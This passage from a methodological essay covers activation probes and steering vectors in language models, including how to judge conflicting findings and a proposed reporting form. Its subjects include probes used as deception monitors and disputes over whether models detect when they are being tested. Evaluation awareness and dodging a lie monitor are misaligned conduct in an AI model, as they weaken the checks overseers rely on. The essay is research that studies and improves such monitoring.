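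Whether a readout is valid depends on what it is used to show. Devbunova's first probe almost perfectly separated benchmark questions from casual chat messages, so it is valid for sorting those two kinds of text, but not as evidence that the model knows when someone is testing it. Similarly, Lampinen and colleagues call their reversed factuality readings a problem of construct validity, because a direction can match our idea of factuality in some contexts but not in others.

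When two findings conflict, a researcher can trust the one whose activations were collected on inputs that match the intended use, the one that holds across conditions, or the one that an intervention confirms. It may also be that both findings are right but describe different properties, or that neither supports the claim based on it.

### Matching the inputs to the use

If a company wants to flag lies in customer-service chats, and two probes have different false-alarm rates, the relevant rate is the one measured on customer-service chats. Matching a probe to its intended use also helps when building it, as Natarajan and colleagues found when they designed probes for particular kinds of deception.

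This rule works for predictions about texts that researchers can sample and label. Researchers can't use it to determine what the probe responds to, because the matched texts may contain the same confound as the deployment texts. That confound may be harmless until the deployment changes.

Researchers often can't collect any examples of the intended use. A developer who worries that a future model will lie on its own initiative has no labelled examples of it doing so. Cooney's detectors did much worse on lies that training had instilled than on lies that a prompt requested, so results from a substitute may not hold for the intended use, even when the two seem similar.

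### Surviving a change of conditions

A finding that holds across formats, framings and conversations is harder to attribute to a quirk of one set of texts. This consistency is therefore better evidence of what a readout means than a match with one use, although all the conditions may share a confound.

The opposite mistake is to reject a finding because its score drops under new conditions, when the new inputs may just contain less information. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, showed this with small transformers trained to combine the results of simulated studies into one estimate. The models received each study's result and sampling error, but had to infer how much the true effects varied between studies. Garg trained probes to predict the total weight the studies should get, which depends on that variation.

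When Garg changed the data so that sampling error dominated, the probe's R², the share of variance it predicted, fell from 0.64 to 0.40. This looks as if the model had stopped representing the quantity so well. To check, Garg calculated a floor, which is the best R² possible from the sampling errors alone, and a ceiling, which is the best possible from the full input. The share of the available range that the probe recovered is

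(R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

| Data | Floor | Probe | Ceiling | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Sampling error dominates | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.82 |

The probe recovered a slightly larger share of what was available under the new conditions, so the fall in R² came from the data. Garg could calculate the ceiling exactly because the data were simulated. With real language models, researchers have to estimate the ceiling, and if their estimate is too low, the share they calculate will be too high.

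The floor is easier to estimate than the ceiling and often just as informative. When Garg compared four well-known language-model probing results with a floor based on the input text alone, some held up and others were largely explained by the text. If the floor is close to the ceiling, even an accurate probe can't show much. For example, word counts alone almost perfectly separate the 400 texts used to study awareness of being tested.

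### Why steering looks like a tie-breaker

A probe can succeed by detecting any difference between two groups of texts. Many researchers therefore want to see that changing the activations changes what the model does. The usual method is steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to the activations as the model processes a text:

h′ = h + αv.

Here h is the original activation, v the direction and α the strength of the push. To validate its probes, *Don't Ask* steered each model's replies to the opening messages of 20 conversations and had another model judge which replies showed more of the intended state. The probes varied in quality, but steering along each one moved the replies the intended way.

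This is evidence that something along the direction affects the model's behaviour, but a confounded direction can pass the same test. In the first two-dimensional example, direction A was (1,0), which is purely the state, and direction B was (0.55,0.83), which mixes the state with multiple-choice format. If the model's behaviour depends only on the state, pushing along either direction changes it, although B needs a push 1.8 times as long for the same effect. Both directions would pass the steering test, even though a multiple-choice text without the state scores higher along B than a plain text with it.

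Real steering vectors show a similar ambiguity. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports on vectors built for Llama-2-7B-chat from 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and attitudes. The study used seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they included an answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. Different prompt types often produced vectors that pointed in very different directions, even when the questions were the same. Sampling error can't explain this, because resampling 200 or more questions gave almost the same vector each time.

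Yet all seven types of vector made the desired answers more likely on average, and none was clearly the best. Two researchers who disagreed about which prompt type finds the real direction could both have cited this test as support. On about a third of the test questions, however, steering made the desired answer less likely, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. Steering worked better on datasets where the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions.

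*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why different vectors can have the same effect. Adding a small multiple αv of a vector v to an activation changes the model's output scores by approximately αJv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of those scores with respect to the activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some vector v₀, then adding v₀ to v changes its direction but leaves its effect on the output approximately the same. We then can't identify a unique v from the model's behaviour.

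The experiments are less conclusive than the argument. They compared mean-difference vectors with vectors along the direction of greatest variation and found mostly similar effects. For sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the effects were close even though the cosine between the two vectors was −0.54. But two vectors that barely change the output would also have similar effects. Also, the sign of a direction of greatest variation is arbitrary, so the method doesn't ensure that the vector pushes the output towards the trait. A conclusive comparison needs cases in which both vectors clearly do so.

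### The best direction for reading may steer poorly

Steering can also give the wrong verdict on a good probe. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, from November 2026, tested a range of directions for truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Each direction had the form

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻),

where Σ is the covariance within the classes and I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, w is the difference of means. As λ gets smaller, the formula corrects more for the way activations vary within each class.

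Stronger steering usually has a larger effect, so the researchers compared directions at strengths that produced the same side effect, measured as the change in the model's next-word predictions on neutral sentences. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best directions for steering were closer to the difference of means than the best directions for probing were. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. For truthfulness, however, steering with the most accurate probe's direction had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering with the difference of means.

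For example, suppose the classes differ by 2 on average in the first of two numbers and not at all in the second. Both numbers have a variance of 1 within each class and a correlation of 0.8. Reading only the first number gives an AUROC of 0.92. The best probe is proportional to (1, −0.8), because subtracting part of the second number cancels noise in the first, and it raises the AUROC to 0.99. But a push along (1, −0.8) also changes the second number, which has nothing to do with the state, so it is a less efficient way to change the state than a push along the first number alone.

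For sentiment, the gap was smaller, and the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means. An intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% better, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers built the directions from texts that matched the steering prompts. The result of a causal test can also depend on the inputs used to collect activations, which makes it harder to use the test as independent evidence for one set of inputs over another.

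### One vector, several effects

In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a vector that steers a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths. One of the tasks is writing with negative sentiment. If the vector's direction represented one concept, increasing the strength should produce more of that concept, not a different task. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards their own task but steer towards an unrelated third task when added together.

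An obvious objection is that these vectors are artificial, since Hewitt optimised them to behave this way, whereas a difference of means comes from activations that the model actually produces. Hewitt answers that averages of activations in thousands of dimensions are strange too, that optimised vectors often steer better, and that anyone who relies on "naturalness" should define it. That request is reasonable, but it doesn't show that differences of means behave like Hewitt's vector. The experiment shows that a vector can steer towards X without representing X. We don't yet know how often this happens with ordinary directions, but researchers could find out by steering at many strengths and checking for behaviours they didn't intend.

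The effect of a fixed vector can also depend on the question. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* that directions for correctness, bias and safety mainly track the probability the model already assigns to each answer. They built a vector to favour correct answers in the base version of Gemma-3-4B and tested it on questions about social bias and safety. The vector favoured whichever answer the model already assigned more probability, even when that answer was wrong.

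Their probing results support the same conclusion. They trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, to pick the one to which the model assigned a higher probability. These probes still tended to pick correct answers on new questions. A steering test on questions that the model mostly answers correctly therefore can't distinguish a direction for truth from a direction for answers to which the model already assigns a higher probability.

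*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that steering along truth directions switched models' labels between "true" and "false" in almost all cases, with or without added context, except in Qwen. But it searched for the layer and strength that switched the most labels, and it counted switches to the wrong label as successes too. The result is evidence that these directions control the model's verdict, which a direction for saying "true" would also do.

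Random directions are a necessary control, because some answers change under almost any push. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* pushed three models towards "unknown" on questions they had answered wrongly and inconsistently. The share of these questions that the models declined to answer rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. Random directions with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. About a third of the 30-point rise in Qwen may therefore come from disturbing the model rather than from the "unknown" direction.

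### What a causal test can decide

Researchers can also remove a direction, which is a test of whether the model needs it. If v has length one, the activation becomes

h′ = h − (h·v)v,

so that every text has a score of zero on that direction. Adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient to change a behaviour, and removing it tests whether it is necessary.

| Result | What it supports | What remains open |
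|---|---|---|
| A push changes the behaviour more than random pushes with the same side effect | Something along the direction affects this behaviour in this context | Whether the direction also contains a confound, and whether its scores are comparable on other texts |
| A push has no effect | This direction doesn't control the behaviour at that layer and strength | Whether another direction does, or whether the readout is accurate anyway |
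| Removal changes the behaviour | The behaviour depended on something along the direction | Whether that was the state or a feature mixed with it |
| Removal has no effect | The model didn't need that component | Whether other directions contain the same information |

The last row matters in practice because Ying and colleagues found five perpendicular directions that all separated true from false statements, so removing one would leave the other four.

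Causal tests such as steering are best for resolving disputes about whether a model uses the information a probe detects. Most conflicts in this field are about what scores mean on different inputs, and steering can't resolve those without evidence about the inputs.

### When both findings stand, or neither does

Some findings conflict only because different things have the same name. For example, Tagliabue and colleagues built two pain directions, one close to the fear direction and the other nearly perpendicular to it.

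This answer is easy to abuse, because a researcher can explain away any failed readout by inventing a new property for it to measure. Each property should therefore lead to a prediction that the other doesn't, or only the label has changed. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a related check in 1959. Measures of the same property by different methods should agree better than measures of different properties by the same method. For example, two readouts of fear from different contrast sets should agree better with each other than either does with a readout of sadness from the same contrast set.

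When the evidence for two conflicting findings has the same defect, it is right to reject both. Doing so doesn't imply that the model lacks the internal state, or that the truth lies between the two conclusions.

### A decision procedure

The five answers suit different situations, and the tests below help identify which one a conflict belongs to. The tests that take less work come first, and steering is used only after the readouts have passed them.

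1. State the claim. Write down what each finding says, about which models and texts, and whether it concerns the presence of a state, a ranking or a level. If the two sentences can both be true, the findings don't conflict.

2. Rule out surface explanations. Compare each readout with a classifier that sees only the text and with directions built from scrambled labels. If these leave almost no room for a readout to do better, get new texts before going further.

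3. Cross the inputs. Apply both readouts to both sets of application inputs, then build a third readout from the two sets of collection inputs together. If the readouts agree whenever they score the same texts, the conflict comes from the application inputs. If they disagree on the same texts, it comes from how the researchers built them.

4. Find which level of invariance fails, and keep only the comparisons that the remaining levels allow. If the loading changes sign, the readout can't have the same interpretation in both conditions.

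5. Test causally. Add and remove each direction at several strengths, and compare it with random directions that have the same side effect. Include cases where the model starts out preferring the opposite answer.

6. Narrow the claim to the conditions where it passed, or withdraw it.

### Does awareness of being tested grow with model size?

Two published claims conflict on whether larger models are more aware of being tested. Both require scores that mean the same thing in every model, which is hard to achieve because researchers build a new direction for each model.

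Both claims have problems at the second step. They rest on the same 400 easily separated texts, and scrambled directions reproduced most or all of the scores that Manek published for four Qwen2.5 models. No one has applied that control to Chaudhary and colleagues' scores, so their trend is unproven rather than refuted.

When Noël crossed the inputs, the trend among four Qwen2.5 models changed sign with the framing. The smallest model scored highest under 11 of the 36 pairs of framings, and the largest under 14. A framing that raises one model's score but not another's behaves like an indicator whose loading differs between groups, so the ranking isn't a fair comparison of the models. This undermines the general claim in both published studies, but it can't explain why they disagree.

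Noël left causal tests for separate work. Steering could show that a particular model uses a representation of being tested, for instance if it made the model behave as it does in announced evaluations. Finding a trend with model size would be much harder, because the same amount of steering isn't equivalent in different models. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, the average variance of activations within a class was about 0.01 per dimension in Llama and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma. Matching the side effects of steering helps, but two models could have the same side effect on neutral sentences and still differ in how easily their behaviour changes.

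Neither finding is valid here, because the existing scores don't support a general claim that awareness rises or falls with model size. They can support a narrower claim, such as that a particular contrast set separates these 400 texts better in some models than in others.

### One truth direction or many?

This dispute mixes three claims. The first is that some direction separates true from false statements across many subjects. The second is that a probe trained on one subject will find that direction. The third is that the model relies on a single direction when it answers.

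Ying and colleagues' joint probe supports the first claim, and the failures of probes trained on single datasets count against the second. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* adds that whether the second holds depends on the prompt. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on two-step sums transferred weakly to facts about cities when the prompt contained only the statement. When the prompt also asked the model to judge the statement, the average AUROC rose to 0.96. The final token doesn't explain why instructions matter, because the results were consistent when the researchers replaced the final colon with a full stop. They didn't examine the model's answers, so their results aren't evidence for or against the third claim.

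Ying and colleagues tested this on 1,024 factual questions. They steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along 14 directions specific to one kind of text and one general direction, and measured the change in the log of the ratio of the correct answer's probability to a wrong answer's. The specific directions raised this log ratio by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, since an increase of 0.05 multiplies the ratio itself by only about 1.05.

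The steering results don't settle whether the general direction is about truth, because all the test questions were factual, which favours directions from factual datasets. The general direction also had to cover sycophantic lying, and steering with the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm on these questions. A test on sycophantic answers could favour different directions.

The effects were also largest where the model was already confident of the correct answer, and close to zero where it preferred the wrong one. This partly fits Yu and colleagues' account, although that account would predict a reversed effect where the model preferred the wrong answer. The specific directions may therefore strengthen the model's existing preferences rather than its tendency to favor true answers.

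Both findings are valid here once we separate the claims. A general direction can be useful for monitoring even if it works badly for steering. However, the claim that the model relies on a single truth direction should be withdrawn.

### Factuality that reverses in conversation

Lampinen and colleagues' probe scored correct answers above incorrect ones in an empty context, but below them for questions about consciousness or chakras after conversations on those topics. The score therefore fails as a measure of whether answers to those questions are true. It may still accurately measure which answer the model currently treats as right, because the model's own answers changed too.

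Surface features probably don't explain the reversal, since the questions and answers stayed the same and the general facts kept their ranking. But whether the general facts keep their ranking depends partly on the probing method. Lampinen and colleagues also ran contrast-consistent search 100 times and kept the 70 probes that were at least 90% accurate on general facts in an empty context. After a conversation, these probes often did worse than chance even on general facts. A researcher who had used only this method might have blamed the probe for the whole reversal.

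The causal evidence doesn't settle which finding is valid. The steering direction that worked in one conversation and backfired in the other came from activations before the answer, while the factuality probe read the answer token. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the representations behind the reversal affect behaviour.

The best-supported claim is that the probe roughly tracks which answer fits the conversation. Its margin on general facts fell after the model's scripted self-criticism, while the model's answers stayed almost as accurate, so it is an imperfect measure even of that. The result from long conversations is the better guide for someone who wants to stop conversations when a model says false things, because it shows that the probe can fail in those cases. The result from an empty context is still valid for short factual questions.

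### What if the state really does change?

A critic could object that this procedure, by requiring invariance, can discard true findings. If a model's representation of its situation really changes with the context, an accurate readout should change too.

Invariance requires only that a thermometer give the same reading at 20 degrees in summer and in winter. Its readings should still vary between seasons as the temperature changes.

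The objection still applies because nobody can observe the state directly. When a score changes, researchers have to infer from other evidence whether the state changed too. They can include items that the context shouldn't affect, check whether behaviour changes in the same way, and see whether the score returns when the context does. Lampinen and colleagues have some evidence of each kind. The general facts kept their ranking, the model's answers shifted along with the topic scores, and the scores swung back and forth as the model played each side of an argument. This makes a real change in the model more likely than a broken probe, but it doesn't show whether the model's beliefs changed or only the role it was playing.

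Training a probe on many conversations, with labels for what is true in the world, can also hide a real effect, because the probe might learn to ignore whatever changed in these two conversations. Such a probe would detect false statements better but be less useful for studying how models adapt to a conversation. Researchers should keep both probes and give them different names.

The claim that the state changed must be testable, or it could excuse every failed readout. For instance, a defender of the size trend could argue that a model may notice human supervisors more readily than a leaderboard, so each kind of awareness has its own trend. Paraphrases of the supervision framing should then all rank the models in the same order. If they disagreed as much as the original framings do, that defence would fail.

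## What should a study report about how activations were collected?

Some disputes about readouts are needlessly hard to resolve because the original studies left out details. Noël, for example, had to reconstruct Manek's scores without knowing the exact prompt format or processing steps. A reporting standard would remove this guesswork. Psychologists, pollsters and brain-imaging researchers have had the same problem for longer, and their experience shows which reporting requirements researchers tend to skip.

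### Rules in psychology, polling and brain imaging

In psychology, Putnick and Bornstein reviewed 126 articles containing 269 tests of measurement invariance. Most of the tests included the configural, metric and scalar steps, and about a third reported partial invariance. The review covered only studies that had tested invariance, so this fairly good reporting may not be typical of the field.

*The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* (Maassen, D'Urso and colleagues, 2023) covers 426 articles with open data. These articles contained 929 comparisons between groups, conditions or points in time, and the original researchers had tested measurement invariance for only 4% of them. Maassen and colleagues couldn't reproduce any of the reported tests. They also ran 174 new tests, of which 26% reached scalar invariance and 58% failed completely.

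Pollsters have more explicit rules. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) lists 12 items in its *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) that researchers must disclose when they release a result. These include the wording and context of questions, the sponsor, the dates, how participants were recruited and any use of AI. Researchers must also provide other details, such as how they screened respondents, within 30 days of a request. They may hold back datasets for up to a year, and if a dataset can never be public, whoever commissioned the research must explain why.

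AAPOR also requires researchers to say if they didn't weight the data or check its quality. Readers can then tell whether the researchers skipped a step or forgot to mention it. Organisations that join AAPOR's Transparency Initiative agree to publish the main items with every public release, according to its *Transparency Initiative Disclosure Elements* (2021). There seems to be no published audit of how many pollsters comply.

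Brain imaging studies have been audited for what they report. Poldrack, Fletcher and colleagues (2008) published a checklist for functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, in *Guidelines for reporting an fMRI study*. Guo, Parlar and colleagues (2014) adapted it into an 83-item checklist and checked 100 clinical studies from six leading journals against it in *The Reporting of Observational Clinical Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Studies*. The median study reported 51% of the items, and the best reported 78%.

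| Item | Studies that reported it |
|---|---|
| Number of participants | 100% |
| Make, model and field strength of the scanner | 98% |
| Instructions to participants | 92% |
| What the stimuli were and how many there were | 69% |
| Order of the preprocessing steps | 26% |
| Effect sizes for negative findings | 0% |

Nearly all the studies identified the scanner, but almost a third did not describe the stimuli adequately. Work on activations could easily have the same gap, since papers always name the model but may print only a few examples from the contrast set.

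In 2016 the Organization for Human Brain Mapping adopted longer guidelines, known as COBIDAS after the committee that wrote them, with the support of 96% of members' ballots. *Best Practices in Data Analysis and Sharing in Neuroimaging using MRI* (Nichols, Das and colleagues, 2016) lists more than 100 items in seven areas. The committee asks authors whether a colleague could repeat the study from the paper and its supplements alone. It suggests that authors may need to explain departures from the lists, but doesn't want the lists to become inflexible requirements.

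Guo and colleagues' audit predates COBIDAS, so it can't show whether the newer guidelines improved reporting, and the later evidence is thinner. *Quality and denoising in real-time functional magnetic resonance imaging neurofeedback* reviews 128 studies in which people received feedback from their own brain activity, and concludes that many of the methods used probably went unreported. *Age-preserved semantic memory and the CRUNCH effect* reports an attempt to follow COBIDAS, but explains that full adherence would have required extensive extra work, such as collecting participants' IQs.

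A reporting standard for activations should therefore be short, perhaps fifteen lines with a linked file for details. Each line should require something a reviewer can check, such as a number, a text or a file. Guo and colleagues had to drop three items from the original checklist because judging them was too subjective. As in AAPOR's code, researchers may write "none" or "not tested" but should not leave a line blank.

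### What to report and why

A study should identify the model by the exact revision of its files, because a developer can replace the files without changing the model's name, and an update can shift a probe's false-alarm rate. It should give the chat template and the full system prompt. Writing "no system prompt" isn't enough, because some templates, including Qwen2.5's, insert a default one. Gemma 2 has no separate place for a system prompt, so Noël had to put the framing in the user's message for that model. A comparison between Gemma 2 and a Qwen model therefore also varies the position of the framing. The study should also report numerical precision, since rounding can make a working probe appear useless.

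The next lines of the form cover the collection inputs. Researchers should publish every contrast set in full, because some confounds are visible only across many texts. A file is better than an appendix because it preserves details such as line endings. If the contrast set comes from an earlier study, the form should name the source and list any changes, as *Assessing and accounting for measurement in intensive longitudinal studies* recommends for psychological questionnaires. Chaudhary et al. and Manek both did this, so readers can rule out the wording of the contrast set as the cause of the disagreement between the two studies.

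Readers also need to know who or what wrote the texts, how the researchers selected them, and how many are on each side of the contrast. Noël varied the share of texts on the smaller side of one contrast set. The correlation between score and model size was +0.80 when the sides were equal in size, but between −0.20 and +0.13 when the smaller side had 5% to 30% of the texts. An unreported imbalance could therefore hide or create a trend.

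Even more importantly, a study should report how many framings the researchers tried, including any they dropped. If each framing has a 5% chance of beating its control by luck, and a researcher tries ten independent framings and reports the best, the chance that at least one succeeds by luck is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Framings tested on the same model aren't fully independent, so the real chance would usually be lower, but readers can't make even a rough correction without knowing how many were tried.

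Researchers should also disclose which decisions they made after seeing the results. Noël originally planned to attribute the trends with model size to the framings if the trends had the same sign in both halves of the data at least 75% of the time. The signs matched 70% of the time. Noël then considered only the quarter of framings with the steepest trends, set a new threshold of 90%, and reached the opposite conclusion from the same data. In the final paper, Noël relies on the correlation between the slopes instead and discloses these changes.

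For extraction, the form should list the layers searched, the rule for choosing among them, the tokens kept, the pooling rule, any truncation and the treatment of special tokens. These choices can affect a score more than the choice of model. If researchers pick the best layer after seeing the results, they should report how much that layer changes when they resample the texts. The form should also state who wrote any responses that the model processed, because recognising someone else's false statement differs from intending to deceive.

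If a study reports a few reference scores, others can check whether they have rebuilt its method correctly. Noël matched Manek's scores to within 0.002 for three of four models, but only after finding the right token filter and line endings and not truncating long prompts. Noël could check these guesses only because Manek had published scores for each model. Publishing the scores of ten individual texts as well would make the check more precise and take up almost no space.

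A study should report the score for every framing, since an average can hide framings that rank the models in opposite orders. Researchers should be careful about putting a margin of error on that average, because framings, like volunteers in a poll, are not a random sample. Researchers write the framings that occur to them and have no list of all possible framings from which to draw at random. When pollsters use volunteers, AAPOR allows them to report a margin of error only if they explain and justify the statistical model behind it.

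A transfer matrix shows where the readout works, and it should include at least one set of texts that removes the most likely confound. Control directions and a text-only baseline show how much of the score could come from the procedure or the wording. Researchers should report these results next to the original score, not only subtract them from it. When Noël expressed seven models' scores relative to their controls, the generalizability coefficient rose from 0.123 to 0.484. But two of the four Qwen2.5 models scored below their controls on average, so part of the increase came from measuring more reliably how far the directions fell short of meaningless control directions.

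If the study uses a threshold, the form should list the texts used to set it, because a threshold that works on one dataset may miss most cases in another. The last line of the form states which models, framings and kinds of text the claim covers, and any conditions in which the readout failed. Claims in the abstract should stay within that scope.

### Matching the requirements to the claim

Every study should identify its model, publish its inputs and describe the extraction. The results it needs depend on what it claims.

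| Claim | Results the study needs | Results it can omit |
|---|---|---|
| A model represents the state | Control directions, a text-only baseline and a test that breaks the likeliest confound | A threshold |
| One model has more of the state than another | All of the above for each model, scores for the same framings in every model, and evidence that the scores are comparable | A threshold |
| A monitor detects the state in use | A threshold, the texts used to set it, and error rates on new texts from the intended use | Scores for framings that the monitor doesn't use |

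Comparing models requires the most framings, probably at least nine pairs by Noël's estimates. A monitor may need only one contrast set, because its users mainly care about how often it is wrong, but they also need to know how many texts each error rate is based on. If a monitor raises no false alarms on 100 harmless texts, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a service that handles a million harmless messages a day would get about 30,000 false alarms daily.

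A company that calls its monitor a "deception detector" implies that the monitor detects deception and not merely the style of the deceptive examples, so the company should also meet the requirements in the first row. It could avoid those requirements by describing the product more modestly, for instance as a classifier for flagging chats that resemble a particular set of fraud cases.

### A completed form

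A hypothetical study compares two sizes of Larch, an invented model family. The first draft used one pair of framings, and the main sentence of its abstract was "Larger models are more aware of being tested, with AUROC rising from 0.72 at 3 billion parameters to 0.81 at 12 billion." To complete the form, the researchers added more framings and two more sets of application inputs.

| Line | Entry |
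|---|---|
| 1. Models | Larch-3B-Chat, revision 4e1a; Larch-12B-Chat, revision 9c07 |
| 2. Template and system prompt | Developer's template; system prompt contains only the framing |
| 3. Precision | 16-bit for the model, 32-bit for averages and scores |
| 4. Contrast sets | 4 test framings and 4 ordinary-use framings around the same 100 tasks, giving 16 pairs; full text in the linked file |
| 5. Authorship and selection | Two researchers wrote 10 framings and dropped 2 for being too long before running any model |
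| 6. Framings tried | All 16 pairs reported; the first draft used 1 |
| 7. Layers | Layer 20 of 32 and layer 25 of 40, fixed in advance |
| 8. Tokens | Average over the prompt, without template markers; no truncation |
| 9. Responses | None; activations collected before the model replies |
| 10. Application inputs | 300 benchmark questions and 300 chat messages; 600 texts with the formats swapped; 600 agent logs |
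| 11. Score for each framing | 3B: 0.60 to 0.76, average 0.69. 12B: 0.58 to 0.81, average 0.70. The 12B model scores higher with 9 pairs and lower with 7 |
| 12. Control directions | 12 per model; AUROCs from 0.37 to 0.63 (3B) and 0.36 to 0.64 (12B) |
| 13. Text-only baseline | Word counts: 0.57 when trained on the contrast sets, 0.95 when trained on other benchmark questions and chats |
| 14. Transfer (average AUROC) | Formats swapped: 0.38 (3B) and 0.36 (12B). Agent logs: 0.62 and 0.63 |
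| 15. Threshold | None |
| 16. Scope | These two models, 16 pairs and three sets of texts; fails when the formats are swapped |

Each control direction on line 12 contrasts two test framings or two ordinary-use framings. Scrambling the labels within a contrast set wouldn't work as a control here, because the difference between the two framings is almost the same vector regardless of the task.

Using the form would change the abstract's main sentence to "In two sizes of Larch, directions from 16 pairs of framings separated benchmark questions from chat messages about equally well (average AUROC 0.69 and 0.70), but tended to rank texts backwards when we swapped their formats."

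The numbers in the original sentence were correct. With 600 texts, each AUROC has a margin of error of about 0.04, so sampling error probably doesn't explain the gap between 0.72 and 0.81. But the gap came from one pair of framings, and line 11 shows that the smaller model was ahead on seven other pairs. Line 14 also weakens the case for the phrase "aware of being tested", because the directions seem to depend heavily on format. Line 14 doesn't show that the models are unaware, since they may treat a benchmark format as a sign of a test.

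### Would this cost too much?

Adding framings increases the number of model runs more slowly than the number of directions. With a test framings, b ordinary-use framings and n tasks, a researcher can build ab directions from only (a + b)n runs, because each framing's average can be used in several pairs. The Larch study needs 800 runs per model to build its 16 directions, compared with 200 for one. It also has to run each of the 1,800 application texts once, however many directions it scores them on. Using 16 directions instead of one therefore raises the total from 2,000 runs to 2,600, or by 30%.

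Noël's experiments on ten small models took about six hours on one consumer graphics card. The additional Qwen3 and OLMo-2 models, of up to 32 billion parameters, took about one more hour on a rented data-centre card. Larger models would need more compute, but controls need the least additional compute when researchers already have the activations. Noël didn't run a direction control on Chaudhary and colleagues' results because it would have meant processing texts again with 15 models of up to 70 billion parameters. Chaudhary and colleagues could have calculated the control from the activations they had already collected, if they had stored those activations separately for each text.

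A full set of framings mainly takes people's time, especially to write good framings and check rewritten texts for mistakes. This is one reason not to require a full set from a study that makes a claim about only one model.

### Prompts and models that researchers can't share

Some researchers have good reasons to withhold prompts. If a developer trains a future model on published test texts, that model may recognise them. Some prompts contain dangerous information or effective ways to bypass a model's safeguards. Licences can also restrict sharing, and Noël's repository leaves out the benchmark texts, which readers have to get from their original source.

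Contamination can affect attempts to repeat a study on later revisions of a model, but not results already obtained on a fixed revision. Researchers could therefore write twice as many framings as they need, publish a random half and report the scores for both halves. If the scores are similar, the published framings are reasonably representative of the hidden ones. Researchers could still use the hidden half to test new models.

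If some prompts are too dangerous to publish, researchers could publish harmless examples in the same format and let an outside reviewer inspect the withheld prompts. They could also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the prompt file that would reveal any later change to it. Readers can't detect a confound from a hash, so the form should name whoever checked the withheld prompts and describe what they tested. If nobody outside the team has seen these prompts, readers should trust the result less, even when there is a good reason for secrecy.

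Outsiders usually can't collect activations from closed models, but the developer can still publish the contrast sets, pooling rule, controls and scores without releasing the model. If the number of layers is confidential, it can give the relative depth of the layer used, such as "two thirds of the way through". Other researchers can then repeat the analysis on open models, as they did with Anthropic's study of emotions in Claude. They couldn't verify the numbers for Claude itself. Anthropic would have to give an independent evaluator access for that.

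### Does disclosure improve the research?

A study can be fully reported and still be bad. AAPOR's code makes no recommendations about research design, and it forbids members from citing their adherence to it as evidence of competence. Nichols and colleagues mainly ask for thorough reporting of experimental design, because no single design suits every study, but they also recommend particular statistical methods where they think the evidence is clear.

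The form proposed here is closer to COBIDAS, because some of its lines, such as the control direction and the transfer score, require an experiment. Researchers who haven't run the experiment can write "not tested", but then they have to narrow their claim. For example, someone who tests only one pair of framings can report how well the readout separates two groups of texts but shouldn't rank models by awareness.

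No form can list every confound in advance, but publishing the inputs lets others look for confounds that the original researchers missed. Open studies are therefore easier to criticise than secretive ones, which gives researchers a reason to withhold material. Noël could reanalyse only the two studies that had released enough material, and argues that this openness should count in their favour. Reviewers could reduce the problem by treating missing information on the form as a more serious fault than an unfavourable result.
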